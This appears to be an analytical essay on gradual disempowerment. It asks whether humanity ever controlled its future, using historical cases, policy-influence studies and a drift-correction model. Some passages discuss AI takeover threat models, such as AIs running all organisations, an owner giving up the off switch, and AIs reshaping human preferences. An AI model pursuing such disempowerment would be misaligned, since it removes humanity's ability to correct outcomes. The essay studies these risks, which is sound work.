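The economist Robin Hanson argues that values will drift a long way with or without AI. Human cultures are very malleable, he says, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, thirty years would bring as much change as 1,500 years would now. Our descendants would soon have values very different from ours, and some of us might live to come into conflict with them.

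Hanson therefore suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a changed future. In his experience, most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. Systems such as ChatGPT had the same effect by making one possible future easy to picture. He thinks people who had understood past changes in advance would have voted against most of them. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he adds that for at least ten thousand years, most of what humans pass on has been cultural, not genetic. People are now building AIs that express human culture, from friendship and music to law, so he counts those AIs as our descendants.

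Garfinkel shares Hanson's view of the past but disagrees with him about AI. He thinks that human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share those biases. On this view, biology limits how far a human culture's values can drift, while an AI's values might end up almost anywhere. A commenter on Garfinkel's note similarly doubted that human values today differ much from those of 150,000 years ago.

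The reply works best against AIs that act on their own values. An intent-aligned AI takes its aims from its principal, and as long as the principal is human, human biology still has some influence on those aims. So Hanson's comparison is more plausible for obedient AI than for the misaligned AI that most of his opponents fear. But if values change at the pace of the economy, as Hanson believes, then even obedient AI should speed up the drift if it speeds up the economy. Hanson allows that AI may bring faster change, and that faster change can make the drift worse for people who care about the not-too-distant future.

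It is also unclear how much drift explains the course of history. Garfinkel thinks that technological and economic change mattered far more. The spread of farming was not caused by people becoming fonder of settled life or less worried about disease. Their values did change, but the new way of life caused much of that change. He guesses that without technological and economic change, an average society in AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from one in 10,000 BC.

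One commenter offered vegetarianism as a counterexample, since it has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural differences can be important and last a very long time. He still expects technology to explain more over longer periods, unless competition becomes much weaker, in which case random drift would matter relatively more.

### How strong has competition been?

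According to the objection, competition and drift have been strong *throughout* history. Farming and the European state are good evidence that competition can override what most people would prefer. But anyone who collects examples of unchosen change will naturally find competition among the causes, and such a collection doesn't show how often people got what they chose.

Assadi himself gives counterexamples. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer and thinks looser rules would make those countries more competitive. Some political constitutions and many features of the world's religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Drawing on Dafoe, he accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does.

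He gives two reasons why this might not last. First, most people now live well above subsistence, and a rich society can keep practices that a starving one would have to abandon. If growth eventually reaches a physical limit while population keeps rising, that margin will disappear. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that competition has little time to weed out institutions poorly suited to any one stage of it. If technology stabilized, competition would have time to do so.

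Both reasons are speculative, but they imply that the force of competition depends on conditions such as how rich people are and how fast technology is changing. Judging by Tilly's rulers, it also depends on whether competitors can make and keep agreements. If competition has been weaker in some periods, people probably had more say over their future then, and they can also lose that influence.

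## When have people steered or stopped a large change?

One clear exception would refute the claim that humanity has *never* controlled its future. In a fair exception, people deliberately worked against an outcome that profit or some other advantage favored, and they succeeded, with lasting results. Such a success falls well short of controlling the future as a whole, but it is more than foragers achieved against farming.

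### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap and stable gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight high in the atmosphere would break CFCs apart, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

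Two years later some two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and at later meetings they agreed to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. They also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and from 1990 the rich members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. In this way the governments changed the payoffs themselves, without the outsider who had to impose the fine in the two-firm game.

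DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. It began to support international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them.

A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would cost 235 billion dollars worldwide between 1987 and 2060, and would avoid 459 billion dollars of damage to fisheries, farming and materials, not counting health benefits. Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals they agreed to ban. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

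Some producers cheated. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### The Atlantic slave trade

Slave ships took about 12.5 million captives from Africa across the Atlantic over three and a half centuries. In the last quarter of the eighteenth century they took about 80,000 a year, and British merchants were the largest carriers.

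In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker committee in London began a campaign to end the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson went round the ports collecting evidence from sailors, and William Wilberforce argued the case in Parliament. In 1792 about 390,000 people, most of whom could not vote, signed petitions against the trade, and Clarkson thought that some 300,000 had given up sugar from the West Indies. Petitions and boycotts are *means of correction*, a term for anything people can use to change or stop an outcome they dislike. These worked slowly, and Parliament banned the trade only in 1807, after years of war with France and the revolution of enslaved people in Haiti.

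Britain's 1807 ban did not end the Atlantic slave trade, because ships under other flags took over much of the business. Roughly a quarter of all captives crossed the ocean after that year. Britain kept a naval squadron off West Africa, paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties, and in 1850 sent warships into Brazilian harbours, after which Brazil enforced a ban of its own. The squadron freed about 150,000 people. The last slave ships crossed in the 1860s.

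The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape calculated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade lost it about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and about 5,000 lives. Much of the economic loss came from dearer sugar and lost business, while planters in Cuba and Brazil gained. Britain seems to have accepted a competitive disadvantage on purpose. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the trade because its Caribbean colonies were already in decline, which would mean that abolition followed the economic trend. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still growing when Parliament acted. If Drescher is right, as Kaufmann and Pape's figures also suggest, abolition is the strongest counterexample to the claim that humanity has never been in control.

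### Human cloning

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Within a few years dozens of countries had banned using the technique to make a baby. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United States Congress never passed a ban.

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep, although a Chinese laboratory cloned monkeys in 2018. The restraint has done little harm, mainly to people who have no other way of having a genetically related child. But it is hard to tell how much the bans on human cloning contributed. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, the risk of miscarriage and malformation would have deterred most doctors anyway, and few people want a clone. A single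 laboratory can also break a rule like this one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

The restraint has held, but it has faced hardly any competition, so Barnett and colleagues are right to give this case little weight.

### The fishers of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a much smaller case in *Governing the Commons* (1990), drawing on Fikret Berkes's fieldwork in the Turkish port of Alanya. About a hundred fishers worked the inshore waters there. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising everyone's costs.

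Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years working out a remedy by trial and error. Each September the fishers listed the usable sites, spaced so that no net blocked the next, and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day until May, because the fish migrate. To see why this is fair, suppose there are $n$ boats and $n$ sites, numbered from 0, and that site $j$ yields a catch worth $v_j$ a day. If boat $i$ fishes site $(i+t) \bmod n$ on day $t$, then after $n$ days its total catch is

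$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_{(i+t) \bmod n} = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} v_j$$

which is the same for every boat. The rule is also cheap to enforce. Whoever is due at the best site will be there that morning and will notice an intruder.

The fishers filed the list with the mayor and the local police, but they enforced it themselves and settled most disputes in the coffeehouse. The fighting largely stopped. Ostrom had no measurements showing that fish stocks recovered, and she rated the arrangement as fragile because it did not clearly limit who could join. Even so, a hundred competing fishers escaped a prisoner's dilemma without an authority imposing the rules on them.

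### Do ordinary citizens move policy?

Campaigns like abolition are rare, and people remember the ones that succeed, so a better guide to everyday influence is whether governments generally do what their citizens want. The best-known attempt to measure this is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Pollsters had asked Americans about 1,779 policy changes between 1981 and 2002, and Gilens and Page checked whether the government adopted each one within four years.

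For every proposal they estimated support at the middle of the income distribution, which stood for average citizens, and at the ninetieth percentile, which stood for economic elites. They also counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against. They then tested how well each measure predicted adoption, first separately and then with the other two held constant:

| Preferences of | Effect alone | Effect with the others held constant |
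|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' support for a policy seems to affect whether it is adopted, but the effect nearly disappears once the model includes the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. When support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, the predicted chance of adoption rises from 18 to 45 per cent. When support among average citizens rises, the predicted chance stays at around 30 per cent. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only because the affluent usually want it too.

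On Gilens and Page's account, the affluent and the organised were influencing policy, so this result fits the view that the public never controlled anything, but it doesn't show that policy changed independently of human choice. All three measures together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government adopted, so none of these groups was firmly in charge.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, three critics, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, went back to the same data and looked at what the majority of each income group wanted, instead of degrees of support. The middle and the rich agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for those only the middle favoured.

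The near tie in wins is weaker evidence of equal influence than it looks, because only 60 of the 185 proposals passed and the rich more often wanted change. If every proposal had had the same 32 per cent chance of passing, regardless of who wanted it, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of the actual count. So the rich did somewhat better, and the middle somewhat worse, than they would have if the government had ignored who wanted each proposal.

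Peter Enns made a different criticism in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He argued that even where the middle and the affluent differ in their support for a policy, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that this kind of agreement is no substitute for influence. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) answered that Gilens's claim about policies the affluent strongly favoured was based on 5.1 per cent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes. Those outcomes could still matter a good deal, since Gilens and Page note that the two groups disagree about such things as taxes, trade and the regulation of companies.

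Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a fault in another of Gilens's methods, which looked only at proposals where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten points. Among the proposals that the rich preferred, those with more support from the poor were more likely to be adopted, and the same was true among the proposals that the poor preferred. But the proposals that the rich preferred passed more often overall and had less support among the poor, so pooling the two sets hid the effect of poor people's support, an example of Simpson's paradox. Once Enns allowed for the difference between the sets, the estimated effect rose from 0.02 to 0.33 for the poor and fell from 0.46 to 0.31 for the rich.

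Enns also warns against concluding that everyone has equal influence. When he simulated governments that listened only to the rich, his corrected method still found an effect for the poor, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. He argues that Gilens and Page's model depends on an unreliable estimate of measurement error. When he treated the public as a single group, its support predicted whether a policy was adopted at least as well as the positions of business groups.

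We can't tell from the data whose preferences count for more. The data also leave out the very rich, since a household at the ninetieth percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two schoolteachers in California. In a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), his interviewer objected that rich people still seem to rule, and that readers had always taken claims about ordinary people's lack of influence as relative. That may well be true, but the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that ordinary Americans have no influence on policy.

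### Does steering only delay things?

Drago uses past successes to rebut the claim that full automation is inevitable. His main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still uneconomic, and the cost fell as manufacturers made more. Drago puts renewables at close to half of electricity production, but they produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. His figure is nearer their share of generating capacity. The example still holds, since solar power now competes on price in much of the world. His other examples are the Apollo programme, which the United States paid for outside normal economic incentives, and the AI industry itself, which grew partly out of a non-profit whose donors expected no return.

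Drago also has a stake in this. His company, Workshop Labs, is building AI that works on behalf of individual people, one of the alternatives he recommends.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people who ban or favour particular technologies "will only delay the inevitable". They note that Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They also cite the United States, which tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

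These are real failures, but the reply has no time limit, so its defenders can call any ban still in force a delay. Drago similarly complains that they can say a technology that arrives early offered no decisive advantage, and that one left undeveloped never mattered much. To test the reply, we have to ask whether there is still pressure to return to the old path. For CFCs that pressure has mostly gone, because manufacturers have rebuilt their factories around the substitutes. The Atlantic slave trade has not come back in 150 years, though forced labour continues in other forms. Cloning is the only one of the three that could still be called a delay.

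A delay can also matter a great deal. At 80,000 captives a year, ending the slave trade a decade sooner would have spared 800,000 people the crossing. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, argues that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions. The essay also argues that delay can do harm, since people will die in road accidents if unions hold up self-driving cars.

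*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the Mechanize argument ignores how large-scale agency might change. Humanity is not yet a well-coordinated agent, but Kulveit thinks it is becoming more of one. The ozone treaty supports his view, since no institution in 1800 could have monitored a gas worldwide or paid a hundred countries to stop making it.

The treaty may still be a poor guide to the long run if, as Assadi suspects, modern freedom of choice depends on wealth and rapid technological change. The older cases suggest that people don't need modern levels of wealth to steer or stop a change. The fishers of Alanya and most of the Britons who signed petitions in 1792 were poor by today's standards. But Britain was richer than its rivals, and relative wealth is what matters when a country gives up an advantage. Also, nobody in these cases was competing just to survive.

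Assadi names three things that could restrain competition in the long run: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can safely ignore their rivals. The ozone treaty and Alanya are examples of coordination. Abolition came closer to world government, because one navy was strong enough to impose its government's policy on other countries' ships.

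### Does AI resemble these cases?

| Case | Who had to change | Substitute | Visible harm | Gain from breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few chemical companies | Yes, within years | Measured hole in the ozone layer | Small after the trade rules |
| Slave trade | Merchants and planters in many countries | Only in part | Testimony from ships and ports | Large |
| Human cloning | A few laboratories | Other fertility treatment, for most | Failed animal pregnancies | Small |
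| Alanya | About a hundred fishers | Not needed | Fights and lost catches | One good day's fishing |
| Replacing staff with AI | A few developers, very many employers | Disputed | Slow and widely spread | Possibly very large |

Developing the most capable AI takes huge computing centres and scarce skills. Drago points out that few people do much to advance the frontier, and that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and then raised the offer by half. AI is like CFCs in this way, since they had millions of users but few makers. But governments wanted CFC production to stop, while most of them want AI. The same model can help an accountant or replace her, and controlling who makes it doesn't determine which. Once a developer releases a model's files, people can also copy them, as they did with encryption software.

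Drago proposes AI that assists workers as a substitute for full automation, and thinks it could stay competitive for a long time, especially if companies start improving it now. Barnett and colleagues reply that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago concedes that his plan has a deadline, because demand for tools that help workers depends on workers having money to spend.

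Visible harm may be the hardest feature to reproduce. A map of the ozone hole or a sailor's account of a slave ship showed people what was wrong. But a firm that replaces its staff with obedient AI may look successful, with higher profits and cheaper services, and each replacement takes away little of anyone's influence.

If the gains from automation are as large as Barnett and colleagues expect, the slave trade is the closest match to it, because in both cases those who hold back lose business to those who don't. Ending the slave trade took sixty years and the strongest navy in the world, acting for a Parliament that hundreds of thousands of people had petitioned.

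## What would count as humanity being in control?

Nobody who made CFCs meant to thin the ozone layer, and governments later stopped most of the damage. Someone who takes control to mean choosing outcomes beforehand will say that humanity was not in control of the ozone layer, because the damage came as a surprise. Someone who takes it to mean being able to put things right will say that it was. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about this, because "control" has at least four senses:

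- *Advance choice*: people decide which large outcome they want and then bring it about.
- *Enforcement*: if nearly everyone wants something to happen, it happens.
- *Correction*: when an outcome turns out badly by people's own standards, they can change it or stop it.
- *Potential*: people can't do any of these things yet, but they could come to do so by steps that are open to them.

Step 1 of the objection and Garfinkel's remark that no generation gets to choose the future are both about advance choice. The ozone treaty is an example of correction.

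People can have one kind of control without another. The research scholar GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asks how people could permanently lose all influence even if engineers knew how to build AIs that switch off when told to. In one path, an AI's owner deliberately gives up the off switch to lock in a system of values, so that even the owner can't undo it after a change of mind. That owner has advance choice but has given up correction. A society could also have enforcement and still correct very little, if its members rarely agreed on what had gone wrong.

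Potential control needs a limit, because otherwise everyone who ever lived had it, since the descendants of Stone Age foragers eventually founded parliaments. GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to meaningfully influence the state and direction of civilisation. Suppose AIs ran every large organisation, and each organisation had a human with a working off switch who dared not use it because rivals would then take over the business. People would have little more than potential control, but on GideonF's definition this could last indefinitely without being permanent disempowerment, provided that they could still agree to use their switches together.

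### Can a supermajority switch off a data centre?

In a 2025 comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim made his version of the objection: "disempowerment" implies losing a control that people have now, and writers leave this control undefined. The definitions he tried out were all forms of enforcement. In the most extreme, whatever humanity unanimously chooses will occur. In weaker ones, a majority or supermajority of a country's citizens gets its way.

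Manheim's test case was an order to a particular company to turn off a data centre and stop running a given AI model. In a liberal democracy, he wrote, a majority can't reliably bring this about, because protections and processes stand in the way. A supermajority probably can't either, and certainly not quickly. He thought critics of gradual disempowerment would therefore have a reasonable point if they argued that the control supposedly at risk is already missing, that companies already ignore laws, and that AI has had little to do with this so far.

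David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disputed the last part. He thought it was wrong about the past couple of years, and about earlier history too if "AI" includes any technology that helps turn money into influence by processing information and modelling people. But he agreed that gradual disempowerment continues an older trend. He said his co-author David Duvenaud would put more stress on how things change once humans become redundant.

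Manheim's data centre example challenges only the stronger versions of enforcement. Let $E(p)$ be the claim that whatever a share $p$ of the people wants will happen. If extra support never hurts a cause, $E(0.51)$ implies $E(0.67)$ and $E(0.95)$, but the reverse doesn't follow. The example counts against $E(0.51)$ and, less certainly, against $E(0.67)$, but it leaves open whether people get what nearly all of them want.

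People may also want some limits on majorities. In *Counting the Many*, Melissa Schwartzberg observes that people who lose under supermajority rules often complain that the rules favour the status quo, but that people often turn to such rules for protection when they believe a majority has violated their rights. If citizens prefer laws that stop 51 per cent of them from closing a business, then the citizens themselves are partly responsible for the company's protection from that majority.

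Another commenter replied that a supermajority could do this kind of thing fairly reliably if it cared a lot. Members of Congress would have a reason to vote as their constituents wished, the president would probably belong to the same supermajority, and laws can do a great deal.

The record of the United States Senate gives this reply mixed support. Since 1917 the Senate has had a rule for ending debate, which at first required two-thirds of the votes and later three-fifths, according to Senator Merkley's office. The American Conservative describes three-fifths as the practical requirement for all legislation, although some budget bills can avoid it. In 2010 the DISCLOSE Act, a bill to make campaign spending more transparent, failed twice under this rule, with 57 votes in favour and then 59. The senators in favour represented over 63 per cent of the population in the first vote and over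 64 per cent in the second, according to the American Constitution Society's *Democratizing the Filibuster* (2021). These figures count everyone in a senator's state, including people who opposed the bill, so they don't show that 64 per cent of Americans wanted it.

Whether a popular law passes depends a lot on where its supporters live. If 70 per cent of voters in every state want it, every senator has a reason to vote for it. If the support comes mostly from large states, the law may fail, because 41 senators can block a bill, and by 2020 census figures they could represent as little as 11 per cent of the population.

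Passing a law may not be enough either. In 2024 both chambers of Congress voted by more than two to one to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that order several times while people kept using the app. This supports Manheim's doubts about speed and reliability, but the majority that failed to get its way was in Congress. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, only about a third of American adults supported a ban.

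Strength of feeling might make up for numbers. *Our current big stupid*, a post about preparing for wider public alarm over AI, guesses that if 40 per cent of people were as worried about AI as its author, the United States would treat making AI chips like enriching uranium. This is consistent with Manheim's comment, because a worried minority can achieve things that a lukewarm supermajority can't. But it means that counting supporters is a poor way to measure enforcement.

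### Uneven power and lost power

The commenter who defended supermajorities conceded that some would fail, particularly those made up mostly of people with little power. But the commenter attributed this to how power is spread among people, which they distinguished from humans collectively losing it. Someone replied, agreeing that the problem was uneven power but arguing that power could quickly shift towards superintelligent AI, and that most people had already lost control.

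The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, has terms for this distinction. *Domination* is when one party has illegitimate power over another. Power can also be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains with the players' consent and for their good. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build a good life for themselves, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

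By these definitions, a dictator dominates everyone else but doesn't disenfranchise humanity, since Bales counts even the whims of a single human as human influence. If one person owned every obedient AI in the world, the other eight billion could be completely dominated without humanity being disenfranchised. Someone who fears for "humanity's control" may mean either domination or disenfranchisement. Manheim's citizens who can't close a data centre may be dominated by the company's owners, but the owners' influence is still human influence.

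Domination requires someone to be dominated, but people can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing out. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich, while the patients gain years of health in which to do what they like. People's lives can therefore get much better while their influence over civilisation stays the same. The reverse is also possible, and Garfinkel's example of *The Matrix* is mainly a case of incapacitation.

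Bales is writing about AIs that seize power. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand and shape, which is closer to the present dispute. His definition of disenfranchisement is also hard to apply to cases like farming. Human actions spread farming, but there was no decision for anyone to influence, and human wishes made little difference. The foragers were therefore disenfranchised only if influence has to come through people's wishes and not just their actions. On that reading, they lost control thousands of years before any machine could replace them. The objection depends on that reading, so anyone who counts influence through actions as enough to show that humanity used to be in control does not answer it.

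It is also unclear what people are supposed to control. In a comment on GideonF's post, Vladimir Nesov asked which civilisation the definition of permanent disempowerment referred to. Humanity might govern itself inside a much larger civilisation of AIs, just as a state can be sovereign without governing its neighbours. Bales describes an extreme version, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the galaxy. He calls this disenfranchisement, because humans would have no say in most of what happened, but he accepts that some would deny it is disempowerment.

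Other writers use the word more loosely. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example. In an online discussion of the paper, he granted that he could have explained the term more clearly and said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. An argument about extinction doesn't need to distinguish the four kinds of control, because extinction would end them all, but gradual disempowerment might remove one kind and leave the others.

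### A model of drift and correction

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows how much correction can matter when advance choice is absent.

Let $x_t$ be the distance between outcomes and what people want after $t$ periods. In each period people correct a share $k$ of that distance, and then competition, accident and changing customs add a new amount $d$, the drift:

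$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + d$$

The distance stops changing when the amount corrected equals the amount added, so that $kx = d$, or

$$x^* = \frac{d}{k}$$

If $d = 1$, the distance settles at 2 when $k = 0.5$ and at 10 when $k = 0.1$. When $k = 0$ it never settles, because each period adds 1 and nothing takes it away. Starting from a world that is exactly as people want it, the distance develops like this:

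| Share corrected | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $k = 0.1$ | 1.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| $k = 0$ | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

Nobody chooses the outcome in any of these three worlds, so by the standard of advance choice they are all equally out of control, and someone who moved from the first to the last would have lost nothing. But life in them would be very different. After one period the worlds are still indistinguishable, so people who had lost most of their power to correct things might see little sign of it at first.

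The drift in the model can have ordinary causes. *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* describes cultural drift as frightening because no individual controls it, even though it is mostly decentralised, visible and driven by banal motives. Halving $k$ has the same effect on $x^*$ as doubling $d$, so AI could make things worse through either, and someone who measured only the final distance couldn't tell which had happened.

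The model exaggerates by making all drift push the same way. Suppose instead that each period's drift is random, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and let $x$ be negative when outcomes miss on the other side. The typical distance, measured as a standard deviation, then settles at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}}$$

This is about 1.2 for $k = 0.5$ and 2.3 for $k = 0.1$, a much smaller gap than the one between 2 and 10. With no correction, the distance still grows without limit, but only in proportion to the square root of time, so it typically reaches about 10 after 100 periods. Weak correction is therefore most dangerous where something like competition keeps pushing in one direction.

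A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what they want, so there may be no single $x$ to measure. An outcome far from what tenants want may be close to what landlords want. Majority preferences can also be inconsistent, as the mathematician Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century and *Democracy and rationality* explains. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Whatever the policy, a majority would like to replace it, so these voters could keep correcting it forever without getting any closer to what they want. The model makes more sense for outcomes that almost everybody dislikes, such as famine or a missing ozone layer.

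People's preferences can also move towards what they have. Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs. In the model, such a shift would reduce $x$ and look exactly like successful correction. To tell the two apart, we would have to know how the preferences changed and whether people would approve of the change if they understood it.

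The objector can also accept the model and reply that $k$ was close to zero for most of history. Foragers who disliked the spread of farming, for example, could do almost nothing to reverse it. If $k$ was that low, the model predicts that outcomes would drift further and further from what people wanted. It is hard to say whether they did, because farmers' children grew up wanting what farmers want, and some changes that nobody chose turned out well. We would need evidence from outside the model to know whether $k$ has since risen and, if so, whether it rose because institutions needed people. But under the model, the objector would have to show that $k$ is close to zero *now*, because if it is higher today, it could still fall, however low it was in the past.

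### A forager, a serf and a voter

One person acting alone has hardly any control over civilisation in any of the four senses, so the comparison below is about what people in the same position could do together. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Forager as farming spread | Serf in England around 1300 | Voter in a democracy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance choice** | None | None | Very little |
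| **Enforcement** | Within the band | Very little against lords | Often, but slowly |
| **Correction** | Local | Weak | Moderate and uneven |
| **Potential** | Remote | Some, over centuries | Considerable |

A forager could argue with the rest of the band or leave it for another, and probably had more say over daily life than most people in later societies. But that influence reached only about as far as people could walk, so foragers could do something about a bad camp leader but not about the spread of farming.

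A serf was a peasant whom the law tied to a lord's land and who owed the lord work or payments. Serfs could work slowly, run away to a town or revolt. In 1381 English rebels demanded an end to serfdom, which Richard II granted and then revoked within weeks. Serfdom was domination in Bales's sense, and on some accounts even a kind lord dominated his serfs, because he still had the power to be cruel. It was not disenfranchisement, since lords and kings are human. But if humanity was in control in 1300 because humans gave the orders, most people had no share in that control.

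Serfdom eventually disappeared from England, so serfs had some potential in the sense that their descendants gained more power. But this took far longer than a lifetime, which is a reason not to treat potential as a substitute for the other kinds of control.

Voters today have at most a slight say over what the world will be like in three hundred years, so on advance choice they are not far ahead of the forager. Their enforcement is patchy, as the DISCLOSE Act and TikTok show. But they do have elections, courts, strikes, boycotts and a press, and their governments can sometimes correct a global problem through treaties. Few would exchange this power for a serf's, though it is uncertain how equally voters share it, given the dispute over Gilens and Page's data.

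If control means the ability to correct what goes wrong, then the claim that humanity never had it is nearly true of foragers, largely true of serfs and false of voters. Most people who have ever lived were closer to foragers or serfs than to voters, but that doesn't change how much people alive now could lose. Swiss women, for example, could lose the vote in national elections, which they gained only in 1971.

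## Did needing people make institutions serve them?

Swiss men gained a general right to vote in 1848, 123 years before Swiss women. Throughout those years, Switzerland depended on women to work, pay taxes and raise its soldiers. This is a problem for the participation reply, the view that institutions have stayed partly responsive to people because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.

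David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributes liberal democracy to competition rather than moral progress. He argues that educating ordinary people and giving them a say in government made a country stronger than its rivals in war and production. The objection holds that competition takes control away from people, but Duvenaud thinks it also gave them some control for as long as the winning armies and factories needed many people.

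### Six claims and two kinds of influence

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep the systems that way *explicitly*, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and *implicitly*, because the systems run on human work and thought.
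3. If the systems rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can spread. A rich industry can buy favourable laws, for example, and grow richer.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people may lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

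The first two claims are about the world so far, so we can test them against history. The later forecasts depend heavily on claim 2, which would also explain why people can correct any of the drift in the model above at all.

Someone who boycotts an airline is using explicit influence. Someone who buys a coffee every morning has implicit influence without trying to steer the economy, and so does the barista, who would leave if the pay fell too low. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes the claim hard to test. Institutions have always needed people, so we can only compare periods in history when they needed people somewhat more or less.

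In the economy, firms need workers and pay them, the workers spend their wages, and firms that make what the workers want earn more. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is around 70 per cent of American GDP and that, when GDP is counted as income instead, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. A household's influence over what the economy produces therefore comes largely from its members' work.

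The figures don't show how equally households share this influence. The loop also depends on workers being free to take another job. On slave plantations, enslaved people did nearly all the work and received almost none of the income. The 60 per cent therefore reflects both the economy's reliance on labour and workers' freedom.

States need taxes, soldiers and officials, and most of what they do depends on people complying without constant force. Police officers and judges use discretion and sometimes refuse an order. A government that abuses the groups it recruits soldiers from risks a coup, and even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers led states to build schools and extend political rights. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in their people and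 became democracies within two generations.

The cultural version of the argument treats beliefs and practices as variants that compete for human hosts. A useful recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it. A harmful ideology can spread too, but if it ruins the community that holds it, that community tends to lose out to others and the ideology disappears with it. This protects people only weakly, because a practice can persist without making its hosts happy as long as enough of them survive. Farming, for example, lasted because farmers became more numerous, even though many of them became shorter and sicker.

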